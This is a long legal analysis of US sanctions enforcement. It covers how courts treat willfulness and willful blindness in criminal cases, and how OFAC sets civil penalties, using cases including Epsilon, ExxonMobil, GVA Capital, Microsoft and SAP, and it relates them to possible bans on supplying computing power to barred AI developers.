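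If the regulation is ambiguous, a court may never consider the defendant's state of mind. According to the Department of Justice, Mahmoud Reza Banki helped run a hawala, an informal network that transfers value between countries without moving money across the border. A jury convicted him of violating the Iran embargo. On appeal, he argued that he had not provided a "service" because he took no fee, and that the transfers were family remittances, which the rules allowed.

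In *United States v. Banki* (2011, amended February 2012), the Second Circuit vacated three of Banki's four convictions. He received a presidential pardon for the fourth in January 2021. Wiggin and Dana's *Family Remittances from U.S. to Iran Not Prohibited by Iranian Transactions Regulations* reports that the court rejected the argument about fees but found the regulation too ambiguous to support a prosecution. The rules expressly let banks send family remittances. *Family Matters* (2011), a commentary on the case, explains that nothing in them specifically prohibited other people from doing so, and that the court resolved the doubt in Banki's favor under the rule of lenity. The ruling on fees matters for computing too, since a cloud company that gives a barred startup free credits would probably still be providing a service.

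The unclear rule in *Banki* was the exception for remittances. The general ban on supplying goods and services to Iran was clear, so the decision is consistent with another case in which the Ninth Circuit (2012), citing *Mousavi*, called the scope of the Iran rules "pellucid".

The law firm Sheppard Mullin expected *Banki* to limit prosecutions for facilitation or evasion, but to be less useful to companies facing civil penalties. Those companies could still argue for lenity, because the Supreme Court has occasionally applied it in civil cases when the same words also define a crime. If that argument fails, the same unclear rule may support a fine but not a prison sentence.

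In 2020, the Second Circuit rejected another government theory but upheld the defendant's convictions, according to Paul, Weiss' *Second Circuit Rejects Evasion-of-Secondary-Sanctions Theory* (2020). The defendant, Mehmet Hakan Atilla, was a senior manager at the Turkish bank Halkbank who had helped Iran gain access to the US financial system. Prosecutors argued, among other things, that he conspired to evade "secondary" sanctions, which the United States threatens to impose on foreign companies that deal with its targets. A threat to sanction a foreign company is not a prohibition that the company can violate, so prosecutors needed to rely on the export of services from the United States.

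### The wrong law

Doli Pulungan, an Indonesian citizen, tried to buy 100 riflescopes in the United States in 2007 and ship them secretly to Indonesia through Saudi Arabia. His clients had told him that the United States embargoed military exports to Indonesia, but that embargo had ended two years earlier. However, the Arms Export Control Act requires a license to export riflescopes "manufactured to military specifications", and the State Department had concluded that this model qualified. A jury convicted Pulungan of willfully attempting to export the scopes without a license, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

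In *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), Chief Judge Frank Easterbrook reversed the conviction. He accepted that Pulungan believed he was breaking the law, but the law Pulungan had in mind no longer existed. The government argued in effect that intent to break one law can substitute for intent to break another. Easterbrook compared this with the rule that a man who poisons A's whiskey is guilty of murder if B drinks it. But the crime is murder in either case, he wrote, and he knew of no court that had transferred intent from one kind of offense to another.

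The remaining evidence was a notice on a retailer's website that it could not export the scope. Easterbrook pointed out that dealers often have contracts limiting where they may sell, and that Amazon had a similar notice on its page for an orange milk chocolate bar. A reader of the notice would not learn that the scope was a military item. The State Department had told the manufacturer in 2003 that it was, but had not published that conclusion. Easterbrook suggested that the department amend the regulation to list the models it had tested. BIS could do the same for chips near a technical threshold.

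*Pulungan* is weaker as a precedent than it looks because the government had conceded that it must prove the defendant knew the legal rules as well as the facts, and Easterbrook expressly left open whether the concession was correct. Other circuits have since required less in arms cases. Patterson Belknap reports that the Second Circuit applied the usual *Bryan* standard. McGuireWoods (2014), discussing a Fourth Circuit decision of that year, writes that a person who knows an export is illegal acts willfully even if he does not know that the item is on a restricted list.

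The decision has more lasting value as an example of how to read evidence. Marquette University Law School's *Seventh Circuit Criminal Case of the Week* (2009) praised the court for separating dishonesty from the state of mind the crime requires. Pulungan had lied to his associates about the number of scopes and where they were going, but his mistaken belief that an embargo was in force fully explained the lies.

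### What a prosecutor must prove

The case of Virgil Griffith illustrates the elements. Griffith, an American researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a widely used blockchain, spoke at a cryptocurrency conference in Pyongyang in April 2019. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to violate IEEPA by providing services to North Korea.

| What the prosecutor must prove | In Griffith's case |
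|---|---|
| A clear prohibition under IEEPA was in force | An executive order and OFAC's regulations barred Americans from exporting services to North Korea |
| The defendant did the prohibited act, or attempted or conspired to do it | He agreed with others to give technical advice on cryptocurrency and blockchain at the conference |
| No license or exemption applied | He had no OFAC license; he argued that he had shared only information |
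| He knew the relevant facts | He knew whom he was addressing and in which country |
| He knew that the conduct was unlawful | The State Department had refused him permission to travel; he later acknowledged in a message that a related plan would violate sanctions |

The related plan was to send cryptocurrency between the two Koreas. According to the criminal complaint, an acquaintance asked Griffith whether this would violate sanctions, and he wrote back that it would. His reply is strong evidence of what he knew by August 2019, but that was four months after the conference. The State Department's refusal came before the trip, but it concerned travel, not the export of services, and a person could know he was breaking a passport rule without thinking that a lecture violated an embargo. Griffith had also posted a picture of his North Korean visa online and spoken voluntarily with the FBI,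 which a defense lawyer could have cited as signs of good faith. He pleaded guilty in September 2021, so no jury had to weigh this evidence. The judge sentenced him to 63 months in prison and fined him $100,000.

Unlike Griffith, a company whose customer hides behind someone else can often dispute that it knew the facts. The closest parallel to a listed AI developer with a front company is the part of *Elashyi* about Mousa Abu Marzook. Marzook, a Hamas leader, had married the brothers' cousin and invested in InfoCom. In February 1993, the *New York Times* reported his role in Hamas on its front page. Within weeks, InfoCom drew up an agreement naming his wife as an investor of $250,000, and it later removed his name from its ledger. OFAC listed Marzook in August 1995, and InfoCom kept paying his wife until 2001.

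The brothers knew that Marzook was on the list and that dealing in his property was unlawful. They argued that the investment now belonged to his wife. Haynes agreed that the jury could not have convicted them if the brothers believed this. But the evidence at trial was that his wife had never paid anything under the agreement. Investigators also found a handwritten list of investors that included "MUSA = 250," which someone must have written after the supposed transfer. A rational jury could conclude that the agreement was a sham and that the brothers knew it.

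### Evidence that the defendant knew

A direct warning is usually the best evidence that a defendant knew his conduct was unlawful. Gavidel's bank twice refused transfers that it suspected were going to Iran, and each time OFAC sent him a letter that referred to the embargo regulations. Amirnazmi's bank declined a $250 transfer in 2002. When OFAC asked about it, Amirnazmi replied that he had not known the sanctions prohibited such a payment, which made it harder for him to claim ignorance in 2008. A warning can also come from a business partner. A freight company repeatedly raised concerns about InfoCom's shipments to Syria, and one of the brothers, Basman Elashi, later told the Commerce Department that the freight company had raised none.

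Refusals are less conclusive because the person refusing may not give a reason. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin (2008) noted that the first person Pulungan approached had refused to help him, but Pulungan did not learn from that refusal that riflescopes needed a license.

False papers are strong evidence of willfulness when the false statement concerns the restriction itself. InfoCom declared that its computers for Syria needed no license. It also understated their value, but it did the same on shipments to other countries, so the false prices were weaker proof that the brothers knew about the Syrian rules. Justia's *International Trade Opinion Summaries* describes a man named Dobek who certified that he understood the arms regulations applied to his products, and then shipped a box labeled "base molding" to Venezuela after telling a friend he needed a box for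 cockpit seals. The Seventh Circuit, which had reversed Pulungan's conviction, called the evidence of Dobek's willfulness overwhelming.

Concealment is the most common kind of evidence of willfulness and perhaps the easiest to misread. Gavidel's faxes described money transfers as sales of newspapers or tea. An InfoCom salesman told a Libyan customer that business could continue "as long as all faxes and letters and shipping are done to Malta". Employees at Brodie's company called Cuba "the Caribbean" or "that island", and its chief financial officer testified that Brodie had told him to keep references to Cuba off future invoices.

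In an earlier Cuban case that Fisher cites, the court stressed that the defendants kept only the business's Cuban connection secret. This is a useful test because a company that hides only the fact that makes a transaction illegal probably knows that the fact matters, while one that hides everything may be protecting trade secrets or avoiding tax. A cloud company that uses code names for all its large customers would look much less guilty than one that used a code name only for a single listed developer.

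McGuireWoods advised companies that reporting their own violations is one of the best ways to show that they did not act willfully, but a report made after the violation is only indirect evidence of what an employee knew at the time of the sale. The law firm also noted that the Justice Department had a policy of not prosecuting companies that made complete voluntary disclosures. The policy did not apply to individuals.

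### Willful blindness to the facts and to the law

A prosecutor who cannot prove actual knowledge may be able to prove willful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong manufacturer bought a French company's deep fryer and copied almost everything but its cosmetic features. It then asked a lawyer whether its version infringed any patents, but did not mention the copying. The Supreme Court found, eight to one, that the manufacturer met both parts of the test for willful blindness, because it believed that infringement was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid finding out. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that willful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not treat it as a substitute.

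Courts accept deliberate blindness as proof that a defendant knew the facts of a sanctions case. In *Brodie*, the trial judge told the jury that it could find knowledge if the defendant had deliberately closed his eyes to what would otherwise have been obvious. On appeal, Judge Fisher approved the instruction but warned that the defendant himself must have been aware of a high probability that the fact existed, and that a conviction could not rest on what he "should have known".

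It is less settled whether willful blindness can also replace knowledge of the law. *Global-Tech*, though a civil case, gives prosecutors some support because the manufacturer had to know that sales of its fryers infringed a patent, which is partly a legal conclusion. In *United States v. Stadtmauer* (2010), the Third Circuit allowed a willful blindness instruction about a defendant's knowledge of tax law, even under the demanding *Cheek* standard. In *Elashyi*, Haynes wrote that a jury could find two of the brothers "aware or deliberately ignorant" of the licensing rules.

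Courts should be able to accept willful blindness to the law under IEEPA if they insist on both parts of the *Global-Tech* test. The main objection is that "willfully" protects people who do not know they are breaking the law, and a person who only suspects this does not know it. But a defendant who is nearly certain that a sale is illegal, and makes sure nobody confirms it, does not have the honest belief that *Cheek* protects.

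*Elashyi* shows how easily a court could relax the second part. Basman said he had relied on a faxed chart of the regulations in which the restrictions on Syria were partly illegible. Haynes replied that he should have consulted the missing information "absent willful blindness". Failing to look up a rule is, by itself, closer to negligence than to deliberate avoidance. Basman's false statements to the Commerce Department made the case against him much stronger.

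Suppose a sales manager at a compute provider is almost sure that the sanctions cover rented processors and tells the company's lawyers not to send him their analysis. A jury could find him willfully blind to the law. If he instead asks for the analysis, receives an uncertain answer and goes ahead sincerely believing that the lease is lawful, he may have been reckless, but he has not acted willfully.

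## Civil penalties without proof of intent: Epsilon and ExxonMobil

If prosecutors cannot prove that a sales manager acted willfully, OFAC can still fine the company that leased the processors. Companies usually settle with OFAC, so courts have seldom reviewed its penalties. The car-stereo wholesaler Epsilon and the oil company ExxonMobil did sue, and both persuaded judges to set their penalties aside, even though IEEPA does not require proof of intent for civil penalties.

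### Car stereos for Dubai

Between 2008 and 2012, Epsilon Electronics, a California wholesaler of car sound systems and video players, sent 39 shipments worth about $3.4 million to Asra International, a distributor in Dubai. OFAC decided that Epsilon had reason to know the goods were going on to Iran, and in July 2014 it imposed a penalty of $4,073,000. The D.C. Circuit decided Epsilon's appeal in *Epsilon Electronics, Inc. v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2017).

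OFAC had begun investigating Epsilon in 2011, when it learned of a 2008 shipment from the company's headquarters to an address in Tehran. Epsilon's president denied knowing about it and suggested that a lower-level employee had sent it. In January 2012 OFAC closed that inquiry with a letter warning that its rules prohibited virtually all American trade with Iran. OFAC kept investigating the sales to Asra, and over the next few months Epsilon sent Asra five more shipments.

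The Iran regulations ban exporting or supplying goods, technology or services to Iran, "directly or indirectly". The ban also covers sales to a buyer in a third country if the seller has "knowledge or reason to know" that the buyer intends the goods specifically for Iran. Epsilon argued that OFAC had no proof that any Epsilon products had reached Iran.

Judge Thomas Griffith, writing for the court, held that OFAC did not need to prove that the goods reached Iran. The clause on third countries requires only an export to someone in such a country and knowledge, or reason to know, that the recipient plans to send the goods on to Iran. Epsilon had argued that the clause was just an example of the general ban on exports "to Iran", so the goods had to get there. Judge Griffith answered that someone who has mailed a birthday card to his brother would say that he sent it to him, even while it is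 still in the mail. He added that the EAR use the word "export" in the same way, since they define it as a shipment out of the United States.

The Iran rule also covers services, so the same reasoning could apply to computing power. A provider would probably break the rule by renting processors to a reseller in Dubai if it had reason to know that the reseller was buying for a developer in Iran. OFAC would not have to trace any computation to the developer, which could be very difficult if only the reseller kept the records.

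### "Reason to know"

Epsilon also claimed that exporters had a safe harbor for goods that went into a foreign distributor's general inventory. Judge Griffith found no such exception. A seller with reason to know that the distributor means to send the goods to Iran is liable even if the goods are first stored in a Dubai warehouse. But he also wrote, "Nobody argues that section 560.204 is a strict-liability rule," and a seller without reason to know is not liable under the third-country clause.

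That remark qualifies the usual description of IEEPA's civil tier as strict liability. The penalty section requires no mental state, but it punishes violations of other rules, and each rule defines what counts as a violation. If a rule contains a knowledge element, OFAC has to establish it before imposing a penalty. Other sanctions rules have no such element. The Russia order in the ExxonMobil case, for example, bars Americans from providing services to a listed person and does not mention what they knew. Liability for violating a particular prohibition is therefore strict only if that prohibition has no knowledge element.

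A compute provider's liability could depend on which rule applies. A provider that leases processors to a listed developer's front company violates the ban on serving listed persons, even if the front deceived it completely. But if it supplies a Dubai reseller that secretly serves customers in Iran, it is liable under the third-country clause only if it had reason to know. This difference makes some sense because a company can usually check its own customer more easily than its customer's customers. Lawmakers writing a compute ban could deliberately make the same distinction.

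"Reason to know" is a much lower standard than willfulness and is close to negligence. OFAC's 2002 guidance lets the agency infer it from circumstantial evidence, such as the parties' course of dealing or general knowledge of the industry. The guidance also covers sales to a middleman who deals "exclusively or predominately" with Iran. The court did not decide whether knowing that a customer deals predominantly with Iran is enough by itself, because the evidence before 2012 suggested that Asra dealt only with Iran.

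Most of that evidence came from Asra's English-language website. It gave an address in Tehran as well as the one in Dubai, advertised a sales network in Iran, and listed only Iran-based dealers. Epsilon had copied photographs from Asra's site into a gallery labeled "Iran" on its own website. A freight record also showed the 2008 shipment going from Epsilon's address to the Tehran company. A criminal conviction could not rest on what Epsilon should have concluded from these facts, as Judge Fisher explained in *Brodie*, but a civil penalty under this rule can.

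OFAC also has an easier task in court than a prosecutor does. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether OFAC had substantial evidence, which means "more than a scintilla" and can be less than a preponderance. Judges may therefore have to uphold a penalty even if they would have weighed the evidence differently. The court upheld OFAC's findings on the first 34 shipments.

### The last five shipments

The shipments from 2012 were different because of emails between Epsilon and Shahriar Hashemi, a manager at Asra who was planning a shop in Dubai. Hashemi worried whether the products could withstand the city's heat, complained that another local shop was selling them, and mentioned customers from Africa and Central Asia. One of Epsilon's owners assured him that the company was not selling to anyone else in Dubai. Epsilon might well have believed that these five shipments were for the shop.

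OFAC did not mention the emails in its penalty notice. In an internal memorandum, it pointed out that Epsilon and Hashemi had written all of them after OFAC's first subpoena. Judge Griffith saw two possible explanations. The two companies might have concocted the emails to hide continuing sales to Iran, or Epsilon might have taken the warning letter seriously and kept selling only because it believed the goods were for Dubai. OFAC had not explained why it preferred the first explanation, or why a company that knew it was under investigation would risk a $250,000 fine per shipment when two of the five shipments were worth little more than $100 each.

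The court sent the five shipments back to OFAC without deciding whether Epsilon was liable for them. It also sent back the whole penalty, because OFAC had treated the sales after the warning letter as an aggravating factor for all 39 shipments.

Judge Laurence Silberman, dissenting in part, would have sent the whole case back to OFAC. The agency's final notice stated that the goods "were sent to Iran", and he could not tell whether OFAC thought their arrival mattered. The majority found the answer in an earlier notice, but Silberman objected that courts review an agency's final decision and may not supply reasons the agency left out. He also imagined an exporter in Omaha who sends goods to his brother-in-law in Chicago for shipment to Iran. The brother-in-law gets legal advice and never ships them. On the majority's reading, Silberman wrote, the man in Omaha has still violated the rule. The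 example may matter little in practice because IEEPA also prohibits attempts.

OFAC rescinded the penalty and settled rather than reissue it, as recorded in a note now attached to its *Enforcement Information for July 25, 2014* (2014). Epsilon agreed to pay $1,500,000, a little over a third of the original amount, according to OFAC's *Epsilon Electronics, Inc. Settles Potential Civil Liability for Alleged Violations*.

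### Eight contracts with Rosneft

Silberman added in a footnote that he would have been inclined to reject Epsilon's liability entirely if the company had also argued that an agency should not penalize anyone under an ambiguous rule that it first interprets in the penalty proceeding. ExxonMobil made a similar argument and won.

In April 2014 the Treasury put Igor Sechin, the president of the Russian oil company Rosneft, on its sanctions list, but not Rosneft itself. The White House had said it was targeting the personal assets of people like him, not the companies they managed. One of its advisers said on television that American companies could not do business with listed people "in their individual capacities". On May 23, Sechin signed eight contracts with ExxonMobil on Rosneft's behalf. Seven completed a deal from 2013, and the eighth extended another agreement.

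OFAC imposed a $2 million penalty on ExxonMobil in 2017. It reasoned that signing a contract is a service and that the order on Russia prohibited Americans from receiving services from a listed person. ExxonMobil sued the same day. In *Exxon Mobil Corporation et al v. Mnuchin et al* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas canceled the penalty because the company lacked fair notice that the contracts were unlawful.

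Judge Jane Boyle described the dispute as one between an agency "that failed to clarify" and a company "that failed to ask". Constitutional due process requires an agency to make its rules clear before it punishes people for breaking them. The rules are clear enough if a company acting in good faith could have read the regulations and the agency's public statements and identified with "ascertainable certainty" what the agency expected. An agency does not have to list every possible violation in advance, because requiring such a list would leave large loopholes.

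The regulations defined services very broadly, but Boyle concluded that they did not give fair notice that the definition covered a signature on behalf of an unlisted company. OFAC had warned in 2013 guidance against contracts signed by listed ministers in Burma, but according to older guidance, prohibitions might vary between sanctions programs. On August 13, 2014, almost three months after Sechin signed, OFAC published a clear warning that covered the Russian case.

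ExxonMobil had worked in Russia for more than twenty years and admitted that it never asked OFAC about the contracts. A judge could reasonably have held this against the company, especially since the Burma guidance described nearly the same situation. Its strongest point was that officials had publicly distinguished between Sechin and Rosneft. A company that could point only to an agency's silence would have a weaker defense.

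Crowell & Moring's *District Court Overturns OFAC’s $2 Million Fine Against Exxon Mobil* stresses that Boyle decided the case on a narrow question. Boyle did not rule on whether the regulations prohibited the contracts, so OFAC can still apply its interpretation to anyone who signed such a contract after August 2014.

To argue that it lacked fair notice, a company would need more than the honest mistake that can serve as a defense in a criminal case. It would have to show that the rule and the agency's statements were unclear to a reasonable reader. The agency could defeat that argument for later contracts by publishing a clarification.

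### How OFAC sets the amount

OFAC starts with a "base penalty", which depends on whether the company voluntarily reported the violation and whether the case is "egregious". The guidelines define an egregious case as a particularly serious violation that calls for a strong response. In deciding whether a case is egregious, OFAC gives particular weight to whether the company acted willfully or recklessly and whether its managers knew about the conduct. A company's state of mind can therefore greatly affect its civil penalty, even when it is irrelevant to liability.

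These are the base penalties for a single contract worth $40 million, at the 2025 amounts:

| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| Company did not report the violation | $377,700 | $80 million |
| Company voluntarily reported it | $188,850 | $40 million |

In an egregious case, the base penalty is the statutory maximum, or half of it if the company reported the violation. In a non-egregious case, the base is half the transaction's value, up to $188,850, if the company reported the violation. If it did not, OFAC uses a schedule that rises with the transaction's value, up to $377,700. OFAC can then raise or lower the base for aggravating and mitigating factors, within the statutory maximum.

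For this contract, a finding that the case is egregious multiplies the base penalty by more than 200. If OFAC treated a three-year lease as 36 monthly transactions, each a separate violation, the base penalty for an unreported, non-egregious case would rise from $377,700 to about $13.6 million. The egregious figure would stay at $80 million because it depends on the total value.

Base penalties can far exceed the value of small transactions. OFAC classified Epsilon's first 34 shipments as non-egregious and set a base penalty of $2,823,000, which was less than the goods were worth. It classified the last five shipments, worth $35,629 in total, as egregious because they came after the warning letter. The base penalty for those five was $1,250,000, about 35 times their value.

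GVA Capital, a venture capital firm in San Francisco, received the maximum penalty. As OFAC (2025) describes the case, the firm's senior managers visited the Russian billionaire Suleiman Kerimov at his estate in France in 2016, and he agreed to invest $20 million in an American company through them. OFAC added him to its sanctions list in April 2018. The next month, lawyers wrongly advised GVA in a legal opinion that the entity holding the investment was not blocked, but warned that no sale or transfer could involve Kerimov, even indirectly. GVA kept working through Kerimov's nephew, whom it knew to be his representative.

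OFAC found four sanctions violations:

| Date | What GVA did | Value |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Signed an agreement moving the stake to a related company | $18.5 million |
| June 2019 | Tried to sell the stake | $20 million |
| August 2020 | Tried to sell it with two other investments | $50 million |
| April–May 2021 | Tried to distribute the shares | At least $18.5 million |

The values add up to $107 million, and twice that is $214 million. OFAC added $1,988,868 because GVA handed over subpoenaed documents 28 months late, which the agency counted as 28 violations. This brought the total to $215,988,868. Since OFAC considered the case egregious and GVA had not reported it, the base penalty equaled the maximum. GVA had received no penalty notice in the previous five years, but OFAC gave it no reduction for that.

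Three of the four transactions were only attempts, but OFAC still counted their full value. The total could have been much larger, because the holding had risen to about $436 million by 2021. OFAC noted that GVA might have had to hand over much more than the $18.5 million it planned to distribute. If OFAC had used the $436 million figure, the maximum penalty for that one attempt would have been about $872 million. A similar dispute could arise over discounted or free computing power, whose market value may be far above what the customer paid.

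OFAC concluded that GVA had acted "willfully", the same word that defines the crime, but it did so in its own proceeding and did not have to convince a jury beyond a reasonable doubt. Paul, Weiss' *OFAC Imposes $216 Million Penalty on Silicon Valley Venture Capital Firm* notes that the notice was neither a settlement nor an admission of wrongdoing.

A related lawsuit disputes OFAC's finding that Heritage Trust, a Delaware trust that ultimately owned the shares, held Kerimov's American assets. Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC Wrongly Accused US Trust of Aiding Sanctioned Russian Oligarch, Lawsuit Says* (2025) reports that a plaintiff named Kerimova told a federal court that the finding was false. If she is right, it is harder to show that GVA dealt in Kerimov's property, although OFAC also relied on the firm's own contacts with him and his nephew.

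### Fines without a jury

In these cases OFAC investigated the company, decided it had broken the rules and set the fine. The Supreme Court cast doubt on this kind of procedure in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), which held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not impose penalties for securities fraud in its own proceedings. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in suits like those common-law courts traditionally heard. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026), the justices gave most weight to the punitive purpose of civil penalties. They also noted that securities fraud closely resembles the common-law claim of fraud.

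The Court recognizes an exception for cases involving "public rights", which Congress may let an agency decide. The Court has never fully defined public rights, but its historic examples include foreign commerce.

Gracetown, a property management company in New York, has relied on *Jarkesy* to challenge an OFAC penalty. OFAC (2025) fined it $7,139,305, mainly because it had received 24 payments on behalf of a company that the listed Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska ultimately owned. OFAC had explicitly told Gracetown beforehand that dealings with him were prohibited. Gracetown sued in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *Gracetown, Inc. Challenges OFAC’s $7.1 Million Penalty in Court* (2026), the company argues that the payments totaled only $31,250 and resulted from a "negligent administrative oversight", and that it has a right to a jury.

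Gracetown makes other constitutional arguments. It calls the fine excessive under the Eighth Amendment, an objection that Epsilon also raised but the D.C. Circuit did not decide. It also complains that OFAC's Russia program, unlike some others, offers no hearing before an administrative law judge.

The government has two main ways to answer the demand for a jury. It can argue that sanctions concern foreign commerce and so fall under the public-rights exception. It can also argue that a jury trial is available later, when the government sues to collect. It made the second argument in a case about another Treasury penalty, for failing to report foreign bank accounts. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *FBAR penalty case dismissed on constitutional grounds*, the government conceded that the taxpayer, Sagoo, had a right to a jury. It said its collection suit gave her one, but the court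 dismissed the suit.

The Supreme Court has since accepted a version of the government's argument. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined four telephone companies about $196 million over their handling of customers' location data. On June 4, 2026, the Court ruled eight to one that the FCC could issue these orders without a jury. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the orders are not binding. The FCC cannot collect the money itself, and no interest builds up. If a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has to sue and prove the case from the beginning to a jury, which does not have to defer to the FCC's findings.

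This ruling probably does not help OFAC much. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* notes that the Court relied partly on an explicit statutory right to a jury before the government could enforce the fines, and IEEPA's penalty section contains no such right. If a company does not pay OFAC, the Treasury's rules allow the Treasury to collect the penalty administratively or refer the case to the Justice Department for a civil suit. Administrative collection looks more like the SEC's powers in *Jarkesy*, which included garnishing wages. A company that sues first, as Epsilon did, gets a judge who defers to OFAC's findings.

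The argument from foreign commerce is stronger. The Third Circuit has allowed the Federal Aviation Administration to impose penalties in its own proceedings for violating the rules on hazardous air cargo, because those rules created technical duties that the common law never had. A ban on supplying a listed company seems to create the same kind of duty. But courts may examine the particular claim, not just the general subject of the law. In *Sun Valley Orchard v. Department of Labor*, the Third Circuit refused to let the Labor Department use its own proceedings to fine a farm under a visa program. Immigration is also among the public rights, but the court thought the claim was too much like a suit for breach of contract. The Supreme Court has agreed to review that decision.

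Apparently no court has yet decided whether *Jarkesy* applies to OFAC. The agency seems more likely than not to win by arguing that its penalties concern foreign commerce, but that argument would not be available for a law against supplying an AI project with American owners and American money. If Congress wanted civil penalties in such a law, it could copy the FCC's procedure and require the government to prove the violation to a jury before collecting. The main drawback is that the agency would lose some control, since the Justice Department could decline to bring some of its cases.

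## Online services with sanctioned users: Microsoft, SAP, Binance and Tornado Cash

Epsilon's staff corresponded with the distributor that bought their car stereos, and ExxonMobil knew that Igor Sechin was signing its contracts. By contrast, an online service may have millions of users, and its software usually serves them without any employee deciding to. If a barred user gets access, it can be hard to identify anyone at the company who intended it.

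US authorities faced this problem in cases against two software companies, a cryptocurrency exchange and a programmer. The table lists them roughly in order of how serious the allegations were.

| Case | What the authorities counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (2023) | 1,339 sales and services | Civil penalties of about $3.3 million |
| SAP (2021) | 190 sales (OFAC); 25,354 downloads and about 2,360 cloud users (Justice Department) | Payments of more than $8 million; no prosecution |
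| Binance (2023) | 1,667,153 trades | Guilty plea; $4.3 billion to the Justice Department |
| Roman Storm (tried in 2025) | One conspiracy | No verdict on the sanctions charge; retrial set for April 2027 |

### Microsoft's resellers

Microsoft sold software in Russia partly through resellers. Its Russian subsidiary helped find customers and negotiate bulk deals, the reseller signed the contract with the customer, and an Irish subsidiary billed the reseller once a year. The customer then downloaded the software and activated it with a key, a process that relied partly on servers in the United States.

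According to OFAC (2023), Microsoft and two subsidiaries committed 1,339 apparent violations between July 2012 and April 2019. OFAC calls violations "apparent" when a company settles before the agency makes a final finding. The companies sold, activated or supported software worth about $12.1 million for barred users, including more than 100 listed or blocked parties. The Russia and Ukraine sanctions accounted for 1,252 of the violations, and those on Cuba, Iran and Syria accounted for the rest.

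In many of these sales, the reseller did not tell Microsoft who the final customer was, and Microsoft did not find out. Even when Microsoft had a name, its screening often failed. The system did not combine the addresses, names and tax numbers held in different databases. It missed names in Cyrillic or Chinese script, as well as companies that were not on the sanctions list but were majority-owned by someone who was. In some cases, Microsoft also failed to recheck existing customers promptly when OFAC changed the list.

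In 2014 OFAC listed Stroygazmontazh, a Russian company in the oil and gas industry. Microsoft's screening at first rejected one of its subsidiaries as a customer, but some employees of Microsoft Russia then arranged the subsidiary's orders under a pseudonym. This hid the identity that had caused the rejection, and prosecutors use that kind of concealment as evidence of willfulness.

BIS brought a related case under the export rules. Bass, Berry & Sims' *International Trade Enforcement Roundup* (2023) describes seven times in 2016 and 2017 when employees of Microsoft's Russian subsidiary caused its Irish subsidiary to make software deals. Microsoft admitted the conduct BIS alleged, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Microsoft to Pay Over $3.3M in Total Combined Civil Penalties* (2023).

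Prosecutors could arguably have charged Microsoft with a crime. Under federal law, a corporation is generally liable for crimes its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, even if they break company policy. But Microsoft discovered the violations in its own review of past sales, reported them, and dismissed or otherwise disciplined the employees. OFAC found no evidence that Microsoft's management or anyone in its US offices had known about the violations.

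Microsoft faced a maximum civil penalty of about $404.6 million. Because it had reported the violations and OFAC considered them non-egregious, the base penalty was $5,960,531.72. OFAC halved that to $2,980,265.86, about a quarter of the value of the sales. BIS imposed a penalty of $624,013, less a credit of $276,382.

OFAC treated Microsoft leniently even though it concluded that the company had shown "reckless disregard" for US sanctions over seven years. Microsoft spent heavily on better screening afterward, but a company that earns more from barred customers than it expects to pay in penalties has little financial reason to do so.

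### SAP's ignored warnings

SAP, a German business software company, let Iranian users download programs and updates from its own servers or from those of an American contractor. It let others log in to cloud services run by companies it had bought in the United States.

In its agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2021), SAP accepted a statement of facts listing 25,354 software downloads to Iranian users between 2010 and 2017. All but 720 went through 14 Iranian-controlled front companies, which had bought the software from SAP's resellers in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Germany and Malaysia. The other 720 went to multinational companies with operations in Iran. About 2,360 Iranian users also had access to SAP's cloud services. SAP earned $5.14 million from the downloads and cloud services combined.

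People inside the company had warned about these problems for years:

| Date | Warning | What SAP did |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | An audit found that SAP did not identify the country of a download, and recommended a tool to check it | Introduced no such check for nine years |
| 2007 and 2010 | Further audits found gaps; the 2010 findings reached the Executive Board | Again made no change |
| 2011 to 2016 | Whistleblowers reported sales to Iranian front companies | Did not investigate adequately; confirmed the reports in late 2017 |
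| From 2011 | Reviews of the newly bought cloud companies found weak sanctions controls, or none | Let them operate separately until 2017 |
| 2014 | An audit recommended screening by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection and roughly where it is | Began screening downloads in July 2015 |

The BIS settlement papers also record that the audit reports went to board members and to the company's US lawyer for export controls.

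The Justice Department became involved when SAP itself disclosed possible violations to the department and to OFAC on September 8, 2017. None of these warnings had brought the department in, but they later served as evidence of what the company had known.

In its agreement with prosecutors, SAP accepted that it had "willfully" supplied technology and services to Iran, but OFAC (2021) wrote that the company had shown "reckless disregard" and classified the case as non-egregious. Both descriptions have some support in the facts. Managers who learn from an audit that their company is not tracking downloads are reckless if they ignore the risk, but they do not necessarily know from the audit that a particular Iranian company is downloading the software.

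Most of the evidence of willfulness came from the sales staff. Senior leaders at SAP's Middle East subsidiary knew that the front companies meant to use the software in Iran in violation of US law. In one instance, SAP employees traveled to Iran to secure sales.

Willfulness is harder to establish for the cloud services. The statement of facts attributes the Iranian users' access to missing controls and names no one who wanted to serve them. But OFAC concluded that SAP knew or had reason to know where the services were going. Leaving a known gap open for years looks more like deliberate avoidance than the single failure to check a chart did in *Elashyi*, though a jury might attribute it to cost-cutting or inertia. SAP accepted the word "willfully" in an agreement that spared it prosecution, so no court decided whether failing to install a filter can be a willful violation.

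Under the deal, SAP paid the $5.14 million it had earned and prosecutors sought no further penalty. The company had already spent more than $27 million on better controls. It promised to cooperate and commit no federal crimes for three years, and the agreement did not protect individuals. BIS's *SAP Resolves Allegations Of Export Control Law Violations* (2021) records a separate payment of $3.29 million and a promise of three audits. OFAC set a penalty of $2,132,174 and treated SAP's payments to the other agencies as covering it.

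The SAP case was the first resolved under a policy that encourages companies to report "potentially willful" violations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *SAP Admits to Thousands of Illegal Exports of its Software Products*. Unless there are aggravating factors, prosecutors presume that a company that reports will get a non-prosecution agreement and pay no more than its gains.

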